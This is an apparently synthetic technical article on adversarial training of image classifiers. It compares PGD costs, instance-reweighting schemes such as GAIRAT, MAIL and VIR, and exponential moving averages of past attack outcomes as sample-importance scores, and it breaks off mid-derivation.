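# Estimating the importance of training samples from past adversarial attacks

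## Adversarial training and the cost of scoring each sample

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, to resist inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm searches for a harmful alteration of every training sample, and the model learns from the altered samples. The search takes up most of the computation. The model gains more from attacks on some samples than on others, so several research groups have tried to concentrate the search on the vulnerable ones. However, the best evidence that a sample is vulnerable is a fresh attack on it, which is the computation they want to avoid. A record of how each sample fared in earlier attacks might be used in place of a new attack.

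### Adversarial examples and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model misclassifies it or its loss rises. (The loss is the number that training tries to reduce. It is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.) For images, the usual perturbation limit, written ε, caps the change to any single pixel value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the task of training against such inputs as a min-max problem, which is now the common formulation. For a training set of n samples it reads:

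$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the i-th input, $y_i$ is its correct label, θ is the model's weights, L is the loss, $\delta_i$ is the change to the i-th input, and S is the set of changes that ε allows. Dividing the sum by n gives an average over the training set. The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average worst-case loss.

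Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on an approximation. The standard one is projected gradient descent with k steps, or PGD-k. For an input x with label y, it starts from a random point within the limit and repeats the following update k times:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

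The altered input after t steps is $x^t$. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel, and sgn keeps only its sign, so every pixel moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, where pixel values range from 0 to 255. Seven steps could change a pixel by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

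A single run of PGD from one random start gives a fairly repeatable measurement of a sample's adversarial loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the altered images ended up far apart. With the weights held fixed, a second attack on the same sample should therefore mostly give a similar loss. Isolated points with a much higher loss may still exist, but gradient-based attacks would not readily find them.

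The model then updates its weights on the attacked inputs. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that a small step against the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks violate the theorem's smoothness assumption and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. Because the theorem concerns the worst case for the *current* weights, standard adversarial training makes new adversarial examples each time it uses a sample, from a new random start, and keeps nothing from the previous visit.

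Adversarial training has improved steadily but still takes a lot of computation. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the 98 CIFAR-10 models under this perturbation limit on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best reached 75.28% robust accuracy (the share of samples still classified correctly under a stated attack) and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists time efficiency as one of four major challenges.

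### What k attack steps cost

Each attack step needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the whole network. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out that this is about the same work as computing the gradient for a weight update. Ordinary training does this work once per sample. Training with PGD-k does it k times for the attack and once for the update, so it takes roughly k+1 times as much computation, or 8 times as much for seven steps and 11 times for ten.

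Other papers give the factor as k. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) counts gradient computations as proportional to the number of attack steps, and *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also puts the computation at roughly k times that of standard training, with k usually between 7 and 20. The estimates differ only in whether they count the weight update. This hardly matters at ten steps, but at one step it determines whether the estimate shows no extra computation or twice as much.

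Measured training times roughly match the count. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes with seven attack steps, a ratio of 6.9 where the count predicts 8. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger ratio of 37, from 55 minutes for ordinary training to 2,027 with ten attack steps. Of those 2,027 minutes, 214 were spent outside the attack, nearly four times as long as all of ordinary training, probably because the model needed more passes through the data to converge. The attack took the other 1,813 minutes, 89% of the total and about 8.5 times the rest, which is not far from the factor of ten expected for ten steps.

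Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of steps, testing each model against a 20-step attack:

| Attack steps in training | Training time (minutes) | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 22.3% | 93.18% |
| 3 | 785 | 41.38% | 89.95% |
| 5 | 1,140 | 43.55% | 85.24% |
| 10 | 2,027 | 47.07% | 87.49% |

Each additional step adds about 177 minutes, so training time is very nearly linear in k, but robust accuracy is not. Halving the steps from ten to five saves 44% of the time and loses 3.5 percentage points of robust accuracy, while using a single step for every sample loses almost 25 points. This makes it appealing to cut steps only for the samples that don't need as many.

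An alternative is to reduce the computation needed to attack every sample. Shafahi and colleagues used the same backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Their model reached 46.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack after 785 minutes of training, while the model trained with a seven-step attack reached 45.8% after 5,418 minutes. Any scheme that treats samples unequally has to improve enough on methods of this kind, as well as on full PGD training, to justify its added complexity.

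### What an importance score is for

An importance score is a number used to decide how much weight, attack effort or sampling probability a sample gets. It has no meaning apart from its use, and these uses differ sharply in how much computation they can save.

To weight the loss, the training code attacks every sample as usual, multiplies each resulting loss by that sample's weight, and updates the model on the weighted sum. A sample with weight 2 then counts twice as much as a sample with weight 1. This may produce a better model, but it saves no attack computation, because each loss is computed on an adversarial example that the attack has already made. The code could skip the attack on a sample whose weight is known in advance to be exactly zero, but that would be selecting samples rather than weighting them.

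BulletTrain, the method of Hua and colleagues, saves computation by varying the number of attack steps across samples. It gives the most steps to samples that the model classifies correctly but that probably lie close to the decision boundary, fewer to samples that look safely classified, and the fewest to those the model already gets wrong. This reduces the computation per sample from k+1 to one plus the average number of steps. Hua and colleagues report a 2.2-fold speed-up on CIFAR-10 for two established variants of adversarial training, with no loss of accuracy on clean or attacked images.

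Selection uses the score to make an all-or-nothing choice about which samples to train on, or which to attack before training on them. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of each batch with ten steps and train on the remaining samples unaltered. They favor samples with a small margin, which the model is close to misclassifying. A rough count gives 3.75 passes per sample instead of 11, with 2.5 for the attack and 1.25 for the losses on clean and attacked inputs. But training on CIFAR-10 took 198.5 minutes instead of 255.6, a saving of 22%, although Ye and colleagues describe it as nearly a factor of two. Pass counts are therefore best treated as an upper bound on what selection can save.

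Both allocation and selection depend on having the score before the attack begins. Informed Data Selection, which Mendonça and colleagues proposed in 2022, scores samples after the attack. As Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, the method makes adversarial examples for the whole batch, ranks clean and attacked samples by loss, and then chooses which to train on. In their timings, it took about 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.7 for full PGD training, and about 250 on the larger Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 230. It was faster than full training only on CIFAR-100, possibly because the baseline runs there were longer. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, and every selective method but one took almost exactly the same time on both, with the exception differing by a few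 percent at most. Yet full PGD training and training without attacks both took about twice as long on CIFAR-100.

Asante and colleagues' own method scores images before attacking any of them. It applies a harmless transformation to each image, such as a flip or a crop, and measures how much the model's outputs change relative to the change in the input. It then attacks only the 20–30% of the batch with the highest ratios. Attacking 20% of the batch halved training time on Tiny-ImageNet, from 230 to 114 minutes, but reduced it only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes on CIFAR-10.

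The evidence conflicts on whether a score computed before the attack picks the right samples. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found 40.3% robust accuracy when they selected samples by margin, 30.2% when they selected the same number at random and 38.0% when they attacked every sample. Asante and colleagues repeated margin selection with a similar network, and the advantage disappeared. At a 20% selection rate, margin and random selection both reached 31.9%, against 36.1% for full training and 38.5% for their own score. Asante and colleagues averaged over three runs, while Ye and colleagues give single figures with no spread. However, Asante and colleagues' margin runs took close to 100 minutes, five times as long as full PGD training, which one extra forward pass per sample cannot explain. Their implementation is more likely at fault than margin selection itself, but the ten-point gain over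 random selection is clearly not reliable.

There is also a theoretical reason to distrust scores computed only from the unaltered input. Asante and colleagues prove that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin at a given point and still change arbitrarily steeply around it. In their construction, the output for the correct class is A at the point and falls by n per unit of distance in some direction, while the output for the other class stays at zero. The margin at the point is A, but a shift of more than A/n in that direction flips the classification, and n can be arbitrarily large. The proof shows that such classifiers exist, but not that trained networks often behave this way. An attack searches the neighborhood of the sample, so it can reveal steep changes that the margin at the point misses. Last epoch's attack also searched this neighborhood, though with older weights.

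### How old is the previous outcome?

An iteration is one weight update on one batch of samples, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. The two are easy to confuse, but the meaning of "previous" in a record of attack outcomes depends on which one is used.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 iterations, the last on a partial batch. Each image is used once per epoch, and the model goes through about 391 weight updates before the image is used again. If the training code reshuffles the images every epoch, 391 is only the average. The gap can be as short as one update, if an image comes last in one epoch and first in the next, or as long as 781, if it comes first and then last. The gap also grows with the size of the data set. For the 100,000 images of Tiny-ImageNet, it averages 782 updates at the same batch size.

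Consecutive batches, by contrast, are one update apart, so the model barely changes between them, but they contain different images. The information that carries over is therefore about the model as a whole, such as its current robust accuracy. BulletTrain averages robust accuracy over previous batches, which helps estimate *how many* samples in the next batch will withstand an attack, but not which ones. Free adversarial training (Shafahi and colleagues) is an exception because it repeats each batch several times in a row, and so processes the same image again after a single update.

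The proposal is to store one number for every training sample. Whenever the training code attacks a sample, it blends the outcome (for example, success or failure, or the loss reached) into that sample's number, a running average in which older outcomes gradually lose influence. When the sample next comes up, the code reads the number before any attack and uses it to set the number of steps or to decide whether to attack at all. The memory required is trivial, 50,000 numbers for CIFAR-10, and reading one takes almost no time compared with a pass through the network. The scheme reuses only the outcome of an old attack, whereas the method of Zheng and colleagues carries the perturbation itself from one epoch to the next. No published paper appears to state and test the whole scheme in this form, though several contain parts of it.

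The record of past attacks can replace a fresh attack only if a sample's vulnerability changes slowly. A sample that withstood an attack 391 updates ago must be likely enough to withstand one now for the score to beat a random choice. That could be true late in training but not early on, when the weights change quickly.

The average must also track any change that occurs. Each sample yields at most one attack outcome per epoch, so a run of 100 epochs gives at most 100 outcomes per sample, over some 39,000 weight updates. An average that needs ten outcomes to register a change will lag by ten epochs, or about 3,900 updates. An average that responds to every new outcome has little lag, but one chance outcome can then reverse the score.

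## What an attack records about a sample

A single attack yields several numbers that could go into a running average of past attacks. The simplest records whether the attack succeeded. Others measure how much the attack worsened the prediction or how many steps it took. Some researchers instead rank samples by quantities that require no attack. In the table, x is the unaltered input, x′ is the input at the end of the attack, y is the correct label and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to class j.

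| Quantity | Formula | Possible values | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 if the model misclassifies x′, otherwise 0 | 0 or 1 | An attack, which can stop once it succeeds |
| Adversarial loss | $-\log p_y(x')$ | Any number from 0 up | A full attack |
| Steps withstood (κ) | Number of attack steps before the model's prediction becomes wrong | Whole numbers from 0 to K, the maximum number of steps | An attack, which can stop once it succeeds |
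| Probabilistic margin | $p_y-\max_{j\neq y}p_j$, at x or at x′ | Any number from −1 to 1 | One forward pass for x, a full attack for x′ |
| Prediction gap | $\sum_j p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')}$ | Any number from 0 up | A full attack and a forward pass on x |
| Average input gradient norm | $\Vert\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\Vert_2$, averaged over epochs | Any number from 0 up | One forward and one backward pass per epoch, no attack |

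### Success, loss and number of steps

An attack's success or failure is easy to interpret, because its plain average is the share of past attacks that broke the sample. But it depends only on where the attack ends, so a sample that breaks at the first step and one that barely breaks at the last both count as 1.

A single outcome is also noisiest for samples near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes from one class to another. If attacks break a sample half the time, one outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for a quantity between 0 and 1, compared with 0.22 if they break it 95% of the time. Averaging outcomes over epochs reduces this noise.

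The adversarial loss is continuous and depends only on where the attack ends. Mądry and colleagues found that it is fairly repeatable across restarts when the weights are fixed. But it has no upper limit, so one very bad outcome can dominate an average for several epochs. The loss is 0.69 if the correct class ends up with probability 0.5, and 4.6 if it ends up with probability 0.01.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* that the size of the loss is a weaker guide to which samples matter in adversarial training than in ordinary training, because adversarial training teaches the model to prevent large losses under attack. They call this the blocking effect.

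Zhang and colleagues' method, GAIRAT, therefore counts attack steps. Before each of the K steps, the algorithm checks whether the model still classifies the altered input correctly, and adds one to a counter κ if it does. A sample that the model misclassifies before any attack gets κ = 0. Zhang and colleagues treat κ multiplied by the step size α as an approximate distance to the decision boundary. With their settings of α = 2 and ε = 8, this can hold for at most four steps, because a pixel can reach the limit ε by then. Larger values of κ still indicate how difficult the sample was to attack, but no longer approximate its distance to the boundary.

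The highest value of κ is also ambiguous, because the algorithm checks the prediction before each step but not after the last one. In a ten-step attack, a sample gets κ = 10 whether it is first misclassified after the tenth step or never. Zhang and colleagues define κ in words as the smallest number of steps that produces a misclassified input, but their algorithm counts every step at which the prediction is still correct. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) also describes κ as this count. The two definitions differ whenever a prediction becomes wrong and then correct again.

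Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, criticize κ for taking only a few values and for depending on the path of the attack. In their example, a 50-step PGD attack stalled after about 14 steps and never broke the sample, so the sample got κ = 50 and counted as very safe. When they added momentum and a search for the best step size, the attack broke the same sample in about 14 steps. They also found that κ is a poor indicator of how close the model is to a wrong prediction. Samples with κ = 7 and κ = 9 had similar typical margins, and margins varied widely among samples with the same κ.

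### Margins, prediction gaps and gradients

Wang and colleagues replaced κ with the probabilistic margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the most likely wrong class. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is 0.2. The model misclassifies a sample when its margin is negative. Their method, MAIL, can measure the margin on either the unaltered input or the attacked one.

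Wang and colleagues call the margin path-independent because the same start and end points always give the same value. But the end point still depends on the attack, so an attack that stalls will leave the sample with too large a margin, just as it leaves κ too high. Only the margin on the unaltered input (the clean margin) avoids this problem, and it takes a single forward pass. It also worked almost as well for weighting the loss. For plain adversarial training, they report 44.25% robust accuracy with the clean margin and 44.10% with the attacked margin under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks. With TRADES, a variant that fits the label on the unaltered image and separately penalizes any difference between the clean and attacked predictions, the figures were 49.52% and 50.60%. A record of past attacks should therefore have to outperform the current clean margin, which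 is almost as quick to obtain.

Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine a clean and an attacked measurement in a method called VIR. The first is the model's probability for the correct class on the unaltered input. The second is the prediction gap in the table, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the attack leaves all class probabilities unchanged. The weight of a sample is

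$$w = a\,e^{-s\,p_y(x)}\;\sum_j p_j(x)\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(x')} \;+\; b$$

where a, s and b are constants. The weight is largest when the model was unsure of the sample to begin with and the attack also changed its prediction a lot. Both factors are continuous, but the gap requires a finished attack and depends on where that attack ended.

*Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training* (Feng, Fan and Sun, 2025) also uses a margin. Its method, VDAT, calculates each sample's vulnerability from the margin and then filters the data, so that adversarial training uses fewer samples. Feng and colleagues tested VDAT on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. They report that it is up to 76% more efficient than leading methods of fast adversarial training, which already use attacks that need less computation than PGD, and that it improves accuracy on both clean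 and attacked images. A margin on the unaltered input suits such a filter better than one that needs a full attack.

The gradient norm is the size of the gradient whose signs PGD follows, but computing it involves no attack and so produces no attack path. Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, average the norm over training because single gradients are noisy. They train one reference model in the ordinary way, compute the norm for every sample at each epoch's checkpoint, and weight all epochs equally. Their method, EasyCore, then keeps the samples with the lowest averages. This average resembles a running average of attack outcomes, but it uses gradients on clean samples and is complete before the robust model starts training.

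### Turning a score into a weight

GAIRAT and MAIL both use their scores to weight the loss. With λ, γ and c as constants, the weights before normalization within the batch are

$$w_{\text{GAIRAT}}=\frac{1+\tanh\left(\lambda+5\,(1-2\kappa/K)\right)}{2},\qquad w_{\text{MAIL}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-c)}}$$

where PM is the probabilistic margin. Fakorede and colleagues give GAIRAT's settings as λ = −1 and K = 10. For plain adversarial training, Wang and colleagues set γ = 10 and c = −0.5 and use the margin on the attacked input.

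Take an invented sample that breaks after three steps and ends the attack with probability 0.25 for the correct class and 0.60 for the strongest wrong one. For GAIRAT, κ/K is 0.3, so the expression inside the tanh is −1 + 5 × 0.4 = 1. The tanh of 1 is 0.762, and the weight is 0.881. For MAIL, the margin is −0.35, which is 0.15 above c. Multiplying by 10 gives an exponent of 1.5 and a weight of 0.182. Two further invented samples show how fast the weights fall:

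| Sample | κ | Margin after the attack | GAIRAT weight | MAIL weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks after 3 steps | 3 | −0.35 | 0.881 | 0.182 |
| Breaks after 9 steps | 9 | −0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.011 |
| Never breaks | 10 | 0.30 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 |

The attack broke the first two samples, but GAIRAT gives the first more than 19,000 times the weight of the second, while MAIL gives it 17 times the weight. With these settings, GAIRAT's formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{2(\kappa-4)})$, which has the same S-shape as MAIL's. GAIRAT's weight is 0.5 at κ = 4 and 0.12 at κ = 5, so a chance difference of one step can change a sample's weight about fourfold.

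Because of this steepness, a scheme also has to specify whether it averages κ or the weight. If a sample's κ alternates between 2 and 8, its average κ of 5 gives a weight of 0.12, but the average of the two weights is 0.49.

VIR's weights are less extreme for samples that the model classifies correctly. For plain adversarial training, Fakorede and colleagues set a = 7, s = 10 and b = 0.007, where b is the minimum weight. If the first sample in the table had probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 for the same two classes before the attack, its weight would be about 0.012, less than twice the minimum. If its clean probability were only 0.20 and the prediction gap stayed the same, its weight would be 0.27, almost 40 times the minimum.

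### Gains that disappear under other attacks

Zhang and colleagues reported that GAIRAT raised the robust accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 from 51.96% to 57.81% against a 20-step PGD attack, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one percentage point. They acknowledged that the method defends well against PGD but less well against some other attacks.

Wang and colleagues measured how much less. They used the CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which replaces the usual loss with one based on the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct class and the strongest wrong class. Against CW, GAIRAT reached 39.86% robust accuracy with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, compared with 51.61% for plain adversarial training. With a wide network the figures were 45.57% and 53.38%. Fakorede and colleagues found nearly the same drop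 for ResNet-18 in their own experiments:

| Experiments | Training method | PGD, 100 steps | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| | GAIRAT | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| | MAIL | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| | TRADES | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| | MAIL with TRADES | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |
| Fakorede and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 51.58% | 51.75% | 47.92% |
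| | GAIRAT | 54.91% | 40.95% | 32.89% |
| | VIR | 56.42% | 52.18% | 48.21% |
| | TRADES | 52.07% | 52.26% | 48.32% |
| | VIR with TRADES | 54.86% | 53.11% | 51.03% |

Wang and colleagues blame κ. They argue that some samples with κ = 10 are vulnerable, but GAIRAT treats them as the safest and gives them almost no weight, which leaves the model open to attacks that don't resemble PGD. They also suspect obfuscated gradients, meaning that the model resists PGD partly because its gradients are unhelpful to the attacker. Fakorede and colleagues found evidence for this with Square, an attack that sees only the model's outputs. Square should be weaker than an attack with access to the gradients, and it was weaker against a wide network trained with plain adversarial training, which kept 60.12% robust accuracy under Square and 54.45% under PGD. The order reversed for GAIRAT, with 51.97% under Square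 and 57.09% under PGD.

The faults of κ are probably not the whole explanation. MAIL has a continuous score and still does worse than plain adversarial training under CW. Fakorede and colleagues also tested the first factor of VIR on its own, which depends only on the clean probability of the correct class and uses no attack steps. PGD robustness rose from 51.58% to 54.50%, but CW robustness fell from 51.75% to 49.61% and AutoAttack robustness from 47.92% to 45.48%. GAIRAT, which uses κ, shows the same pattern more strongly. Fakorede and colleagues suggest that steep weights leave the less vulnerable samples with too little influence, which fits these results better than the faults of κ do.

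The full VIR method avoids the loss but gains little over plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. The improvement is 0.29 points with ResNet-18, which is within the spread between runs, and 0.04 with a wide network. Adding VIR to TRADES gives a clearer gain of 2.7 points with ResNet-18 and 1.5 with the wide network. VIR leaves all weights at 1 for the first 75 of 115 epochs, because the model has not yet learned enough for its scores to be informative. Its results therefore don't show whether scores from the first two thirds of training are useful.

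MAIL improves TRADES by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, almost as much as VIR does. With TRADES, Wang and colleagues use much flatter weights, with γ = 2 and c = 0, so the largest possible weight is only 7.4 times the smallest. GAIRAT's weights can differ by a factor of more than 160,000. Comparing κ with the margin therefore changes both the score and the steepness of the weights, so the comparison can't show which matters more.

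A stored attack outcome may describe only a sample's robustness to the attack used in training. A sample can withstand PGD in every epoch because PGD stalls on it. Averaging over epochs removes random errors but not this one, because it recurs each time.

### Do vulnerable samples deserve more weight?

Zhang and colleagues favor vulnerable samples because adversarial training strains the capacity of the network. Networks that fit ordinary training data perfectly still make errors on adversarial training data after 100 epochs. As training continues, more samples withstand the attack, and they argue that this growing majority outweighs the few samples the model could still learn from. They link this to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Wang and colleagues give vulnerable samples more weight for similar reasons, and Feng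 and colleagues filter out samples far from the boundary, which they consider less important for robustness.

EasyCore does the opposite and keeps the easy samples. Ramesh and colleagues argue that hard samples, those with a high average gradient norm, are often atypical of their class and make the boundary more curved, and therefore easier to cross. After ordinary training on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10, a model had 56.11% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.51% after training on a random 60%. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 89.57% compared with 93.30%.

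*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured a sample's difficulty by how often the model got it wrong during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

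Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to memorization. When the training set included the 5,000 hardest images, the model eventually classified up to 100% of them correctly under attack. When it left them out, the model classified 0% of them correctly, so it had learned nothing from the other images that transferred to these. Adversarial training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% robust accuracy on the test set, below the 10% expected from guessing, while training on the 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%. Lee and colleagues also prove that hard examples reduce robustness in a simplified model, but they assume that these examples contain no robust features, so the experiments are stronger evidence. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the decline in test performance to fitting hard adversarial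 examples.

The difference between ordinary and adversarial training does not settle the dispute. EasyCore's largest gain on CIFAR-10 came from ordinary training, against an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. But when Ramesh and colleagues used TRADES and the full limit of 8, the easy samples still did better than a random 60% of the samples (48.01% to 46.27%). Lee and colleagues used adversarial training throughout, and the benefit of removing hard samples shrank as they lowered the perturbation limit.

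The sample budget explains more of it. Ramesh and colleagues compare subsets of equal size, so they show which samples to keep when most of the data must be removed, but not that removing samples improves on the full set. A rough comparison across papers suggests that it doesn't at this scale. TRADES trained on all of CIFAR-10 reached about 52% robust accuracy with the same type of network in both sets of experiments in the table above, under a longer PGD attack. GAIRAT and MAIL keep every sample and only change the weights. But the budget can't explain Lee and colleagues' result, because their smaller training set beat the full one. Their robust accuracy began to decline only once they removed more than about 20% of the images.

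The case for favoring vulnerable samples is weaker when models are evaluated with AutoAttack. GAIRAT then scores more than 11 points below plain adversarial training, MAIL scores slightly below it and VIR scores about the same. MAIL and VIR still improve results when combined with TRADES, but there the weight increases the penalty for a difference between the clean and attacked predictions and leaves the pressure to fit the label unchanged. This is compatible with the findings of Lee and colleagues, who attribute the harm to memorizing labels. Their method keeps the hard samples and softens their labels in proportion to difficulty. Li and Spratling (2025) and *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2023) also propose stronger regularization for vulnerable samples. It may therefore be better to train vulnerable samples more strongly toward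 stable predictions and less strongly toward their exact labels.

The two camps also select different samples. GAIRAT is meant to emphasize samples that are near the boundary now, but κ is 0 for anything the model already misclassifies, so mislabeled and hopeless images also get the highest weight. Zhang and colleagues note that such outliers could be discarded, but they keep them. Lee and colleagues select images that the model has repeatedly misclassified. A single attack outcome can't distinguish samples near the boundary from those the model keeps getting wrong, but a history might. If the attack succeeded on a sample in five of the last ten epochs, the sample is probably near the boundary, while if it succeeded in all ten, the model may be unable to learn the sample. In BulletTrain, Hua and colleagues similarly distinguish boundary samples from outliers. If the distinction holds, attack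 effort should peak at intermediate values of the average and fall again as the average approaches 1.

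## How the running average works and how to set its smoothing parameter

An exponential moving average is a running average in which each older observation counts for a constant factor less than the next. For attack outcomes, the training code updates a sample's stored score s after every attack on that sample:

$$s \leftarrow \beta s + (1-\beta)\,y$$

Here y is the outcome of the new attack and β is the smoothing parameter, a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the new score is nine tenths old score and one tenth new outcome. With β = 0, the new score is the latest outcome. In most of what follows, y is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the score s estimates the chance that the next attack will succeed. The update also works when y is a loss or a margin.

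Substituting the formula into itself shows how much each past outcome counts. After t attacks, starting from $s_0$, the score is

$$s_t = \beta^{t}s_0 + (1-\beta)\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\beta^{j}\,y_{t-j}$$

An outcome from j attacks ago therefore has weight $(1-\beta)\beta^j$. The weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on for β = 0.5, and 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on for β = 0.9. After t attacks, the outcome weights and the starting value's weight, $\beta^t$, add up to 1.

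Some papers put the parameter on the new observation instead. *State Space Models, Kalman Filtering, and Regime Switching*, an online chapter on forecasting, uses α for that weight, so α = 1 − β and the average responds quickly when α is large. Readers can't tell which convention a paper follows from the letter alone. *Accelerating Deep Learning with Dynamic Data Pruning* (Raju, Daruwalla and Lipasti, 2021) sets α = 0.8 for its averages. *Data-Efficient Training by Evolved Sampling* (Cheng, Li and Bian, 2025) lists a "decay parameter" of 0.8 for the same method, so the 0.8 probably applies to the old average. In that case an outcome loses half its weight after about three updates, whereas under the other convention it would lose 80% after one.

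The update frequency matters just as much. Adam, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, keeps running averages of the gradient and its square, with default parameters of 0.9 and 0.999. It updates them at every iteration, so with β = 0.999 a gradient loses half its weight after 693 iterations, which is less than two epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. BulletTrain also applies its momentum p once per batch. A per-sample score changes only once per epoch, so 0.999 would give it a half-life of 693 epochs, and defaults therefore don't transfer between the two settings.

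### One sample under two settings

In a made-up example, a sample starts with a score of 0.5. The attack breaks it in the first, second and fourth epochs and in none of the next four.

| Epoch | Outcome | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.536 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.719 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.359 | 0.524 |
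| 6 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.471 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.424 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.382 |

Suppose the code gives a strong attack to any sample with a score above 0.5. With β = 0.5, the sample loses its strong attack after epoch 3, regains it after epoch 4 and loses it for good after epoch 5. With β = 0.9, the score crosses 0.5 only once, after epoch 6.

The higher setting is only one epoch slower here because its score had never risen far above 0.5. If the attack had broken the sample in many earlier epochs, both scores would have been close to 1. One failed attack would then bring the score just below 0.5 with β = 0.5, but it would take seven failed attacks in a row with β = 0.9.

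Which final score is better depends on whether the sample really became robust after epoch 4. If it did, 0.045 is much closer to the truth. If its chance of breaking never changed and the last four attacks failed by luck, the best estimate is the plain average, 0.375, and 0.382 is very close to it. That closeness is partly a coincidence, because more than half of the 0.382 comes from the starting value.

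### Starting values and bias correction

After eight outcomes with β = 0.9, the starting value still has a weight of $0.9^8$, or 0.43, and contributes 0.215 to the score. With β = 0.5 its weight is only 0.004.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, derived a correction for this. Their averages start at zero, so if the quantity has a constant mean, the expected value of the average after t updates is only $1-\beta^t$ times that mean. Dividing by $1-\beta^t$ removes the bias. When the start is not zero, the code must first subtract what remains of it:

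$$\hat{s}_t = \frac{s_t-\beta^{t}s_0}{1-\beta^{t}}$$

For the sample above with β = 0.9, this gives (0.382 − 0.215)/0.570 = 0.292. The corrected score is below the plain average of 0.375 because the successful attacks came early and so count less.

In Adam, the correction prevents overly large steps early in training. It is less clearly useful for attack outcomes. After a sample's first attack, the corrected score equals the outcome, 0 or 1, whatever the value of β, so a scheme that skips samples with low scores would skip some after a single failed attack. An uncorrected score moves away from its starting value only as evidence accumulates. A reasonable starting value is the attack's current success rate over the whole training set, which is the best guess for a sample with no history.

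The correction also does not change the ranking of samples that have the same starting value and number of outcomes. It does affect comparisons with a fixed threshold and comparisons between samples with different numbers of outcomes, which occur once the code starts skipping attacks.

### The trade-off between noise and delay

Suppose first that a sample's chance of breaking, p, stays constant and that its outcomes are independent. A single outcome has variance p(1−p). Each update multiplies the variance of the old score by β² and adds (1−β)² times the variance of the new outcome. After many updates the variance V settles at the value that an update leaves unchanged:

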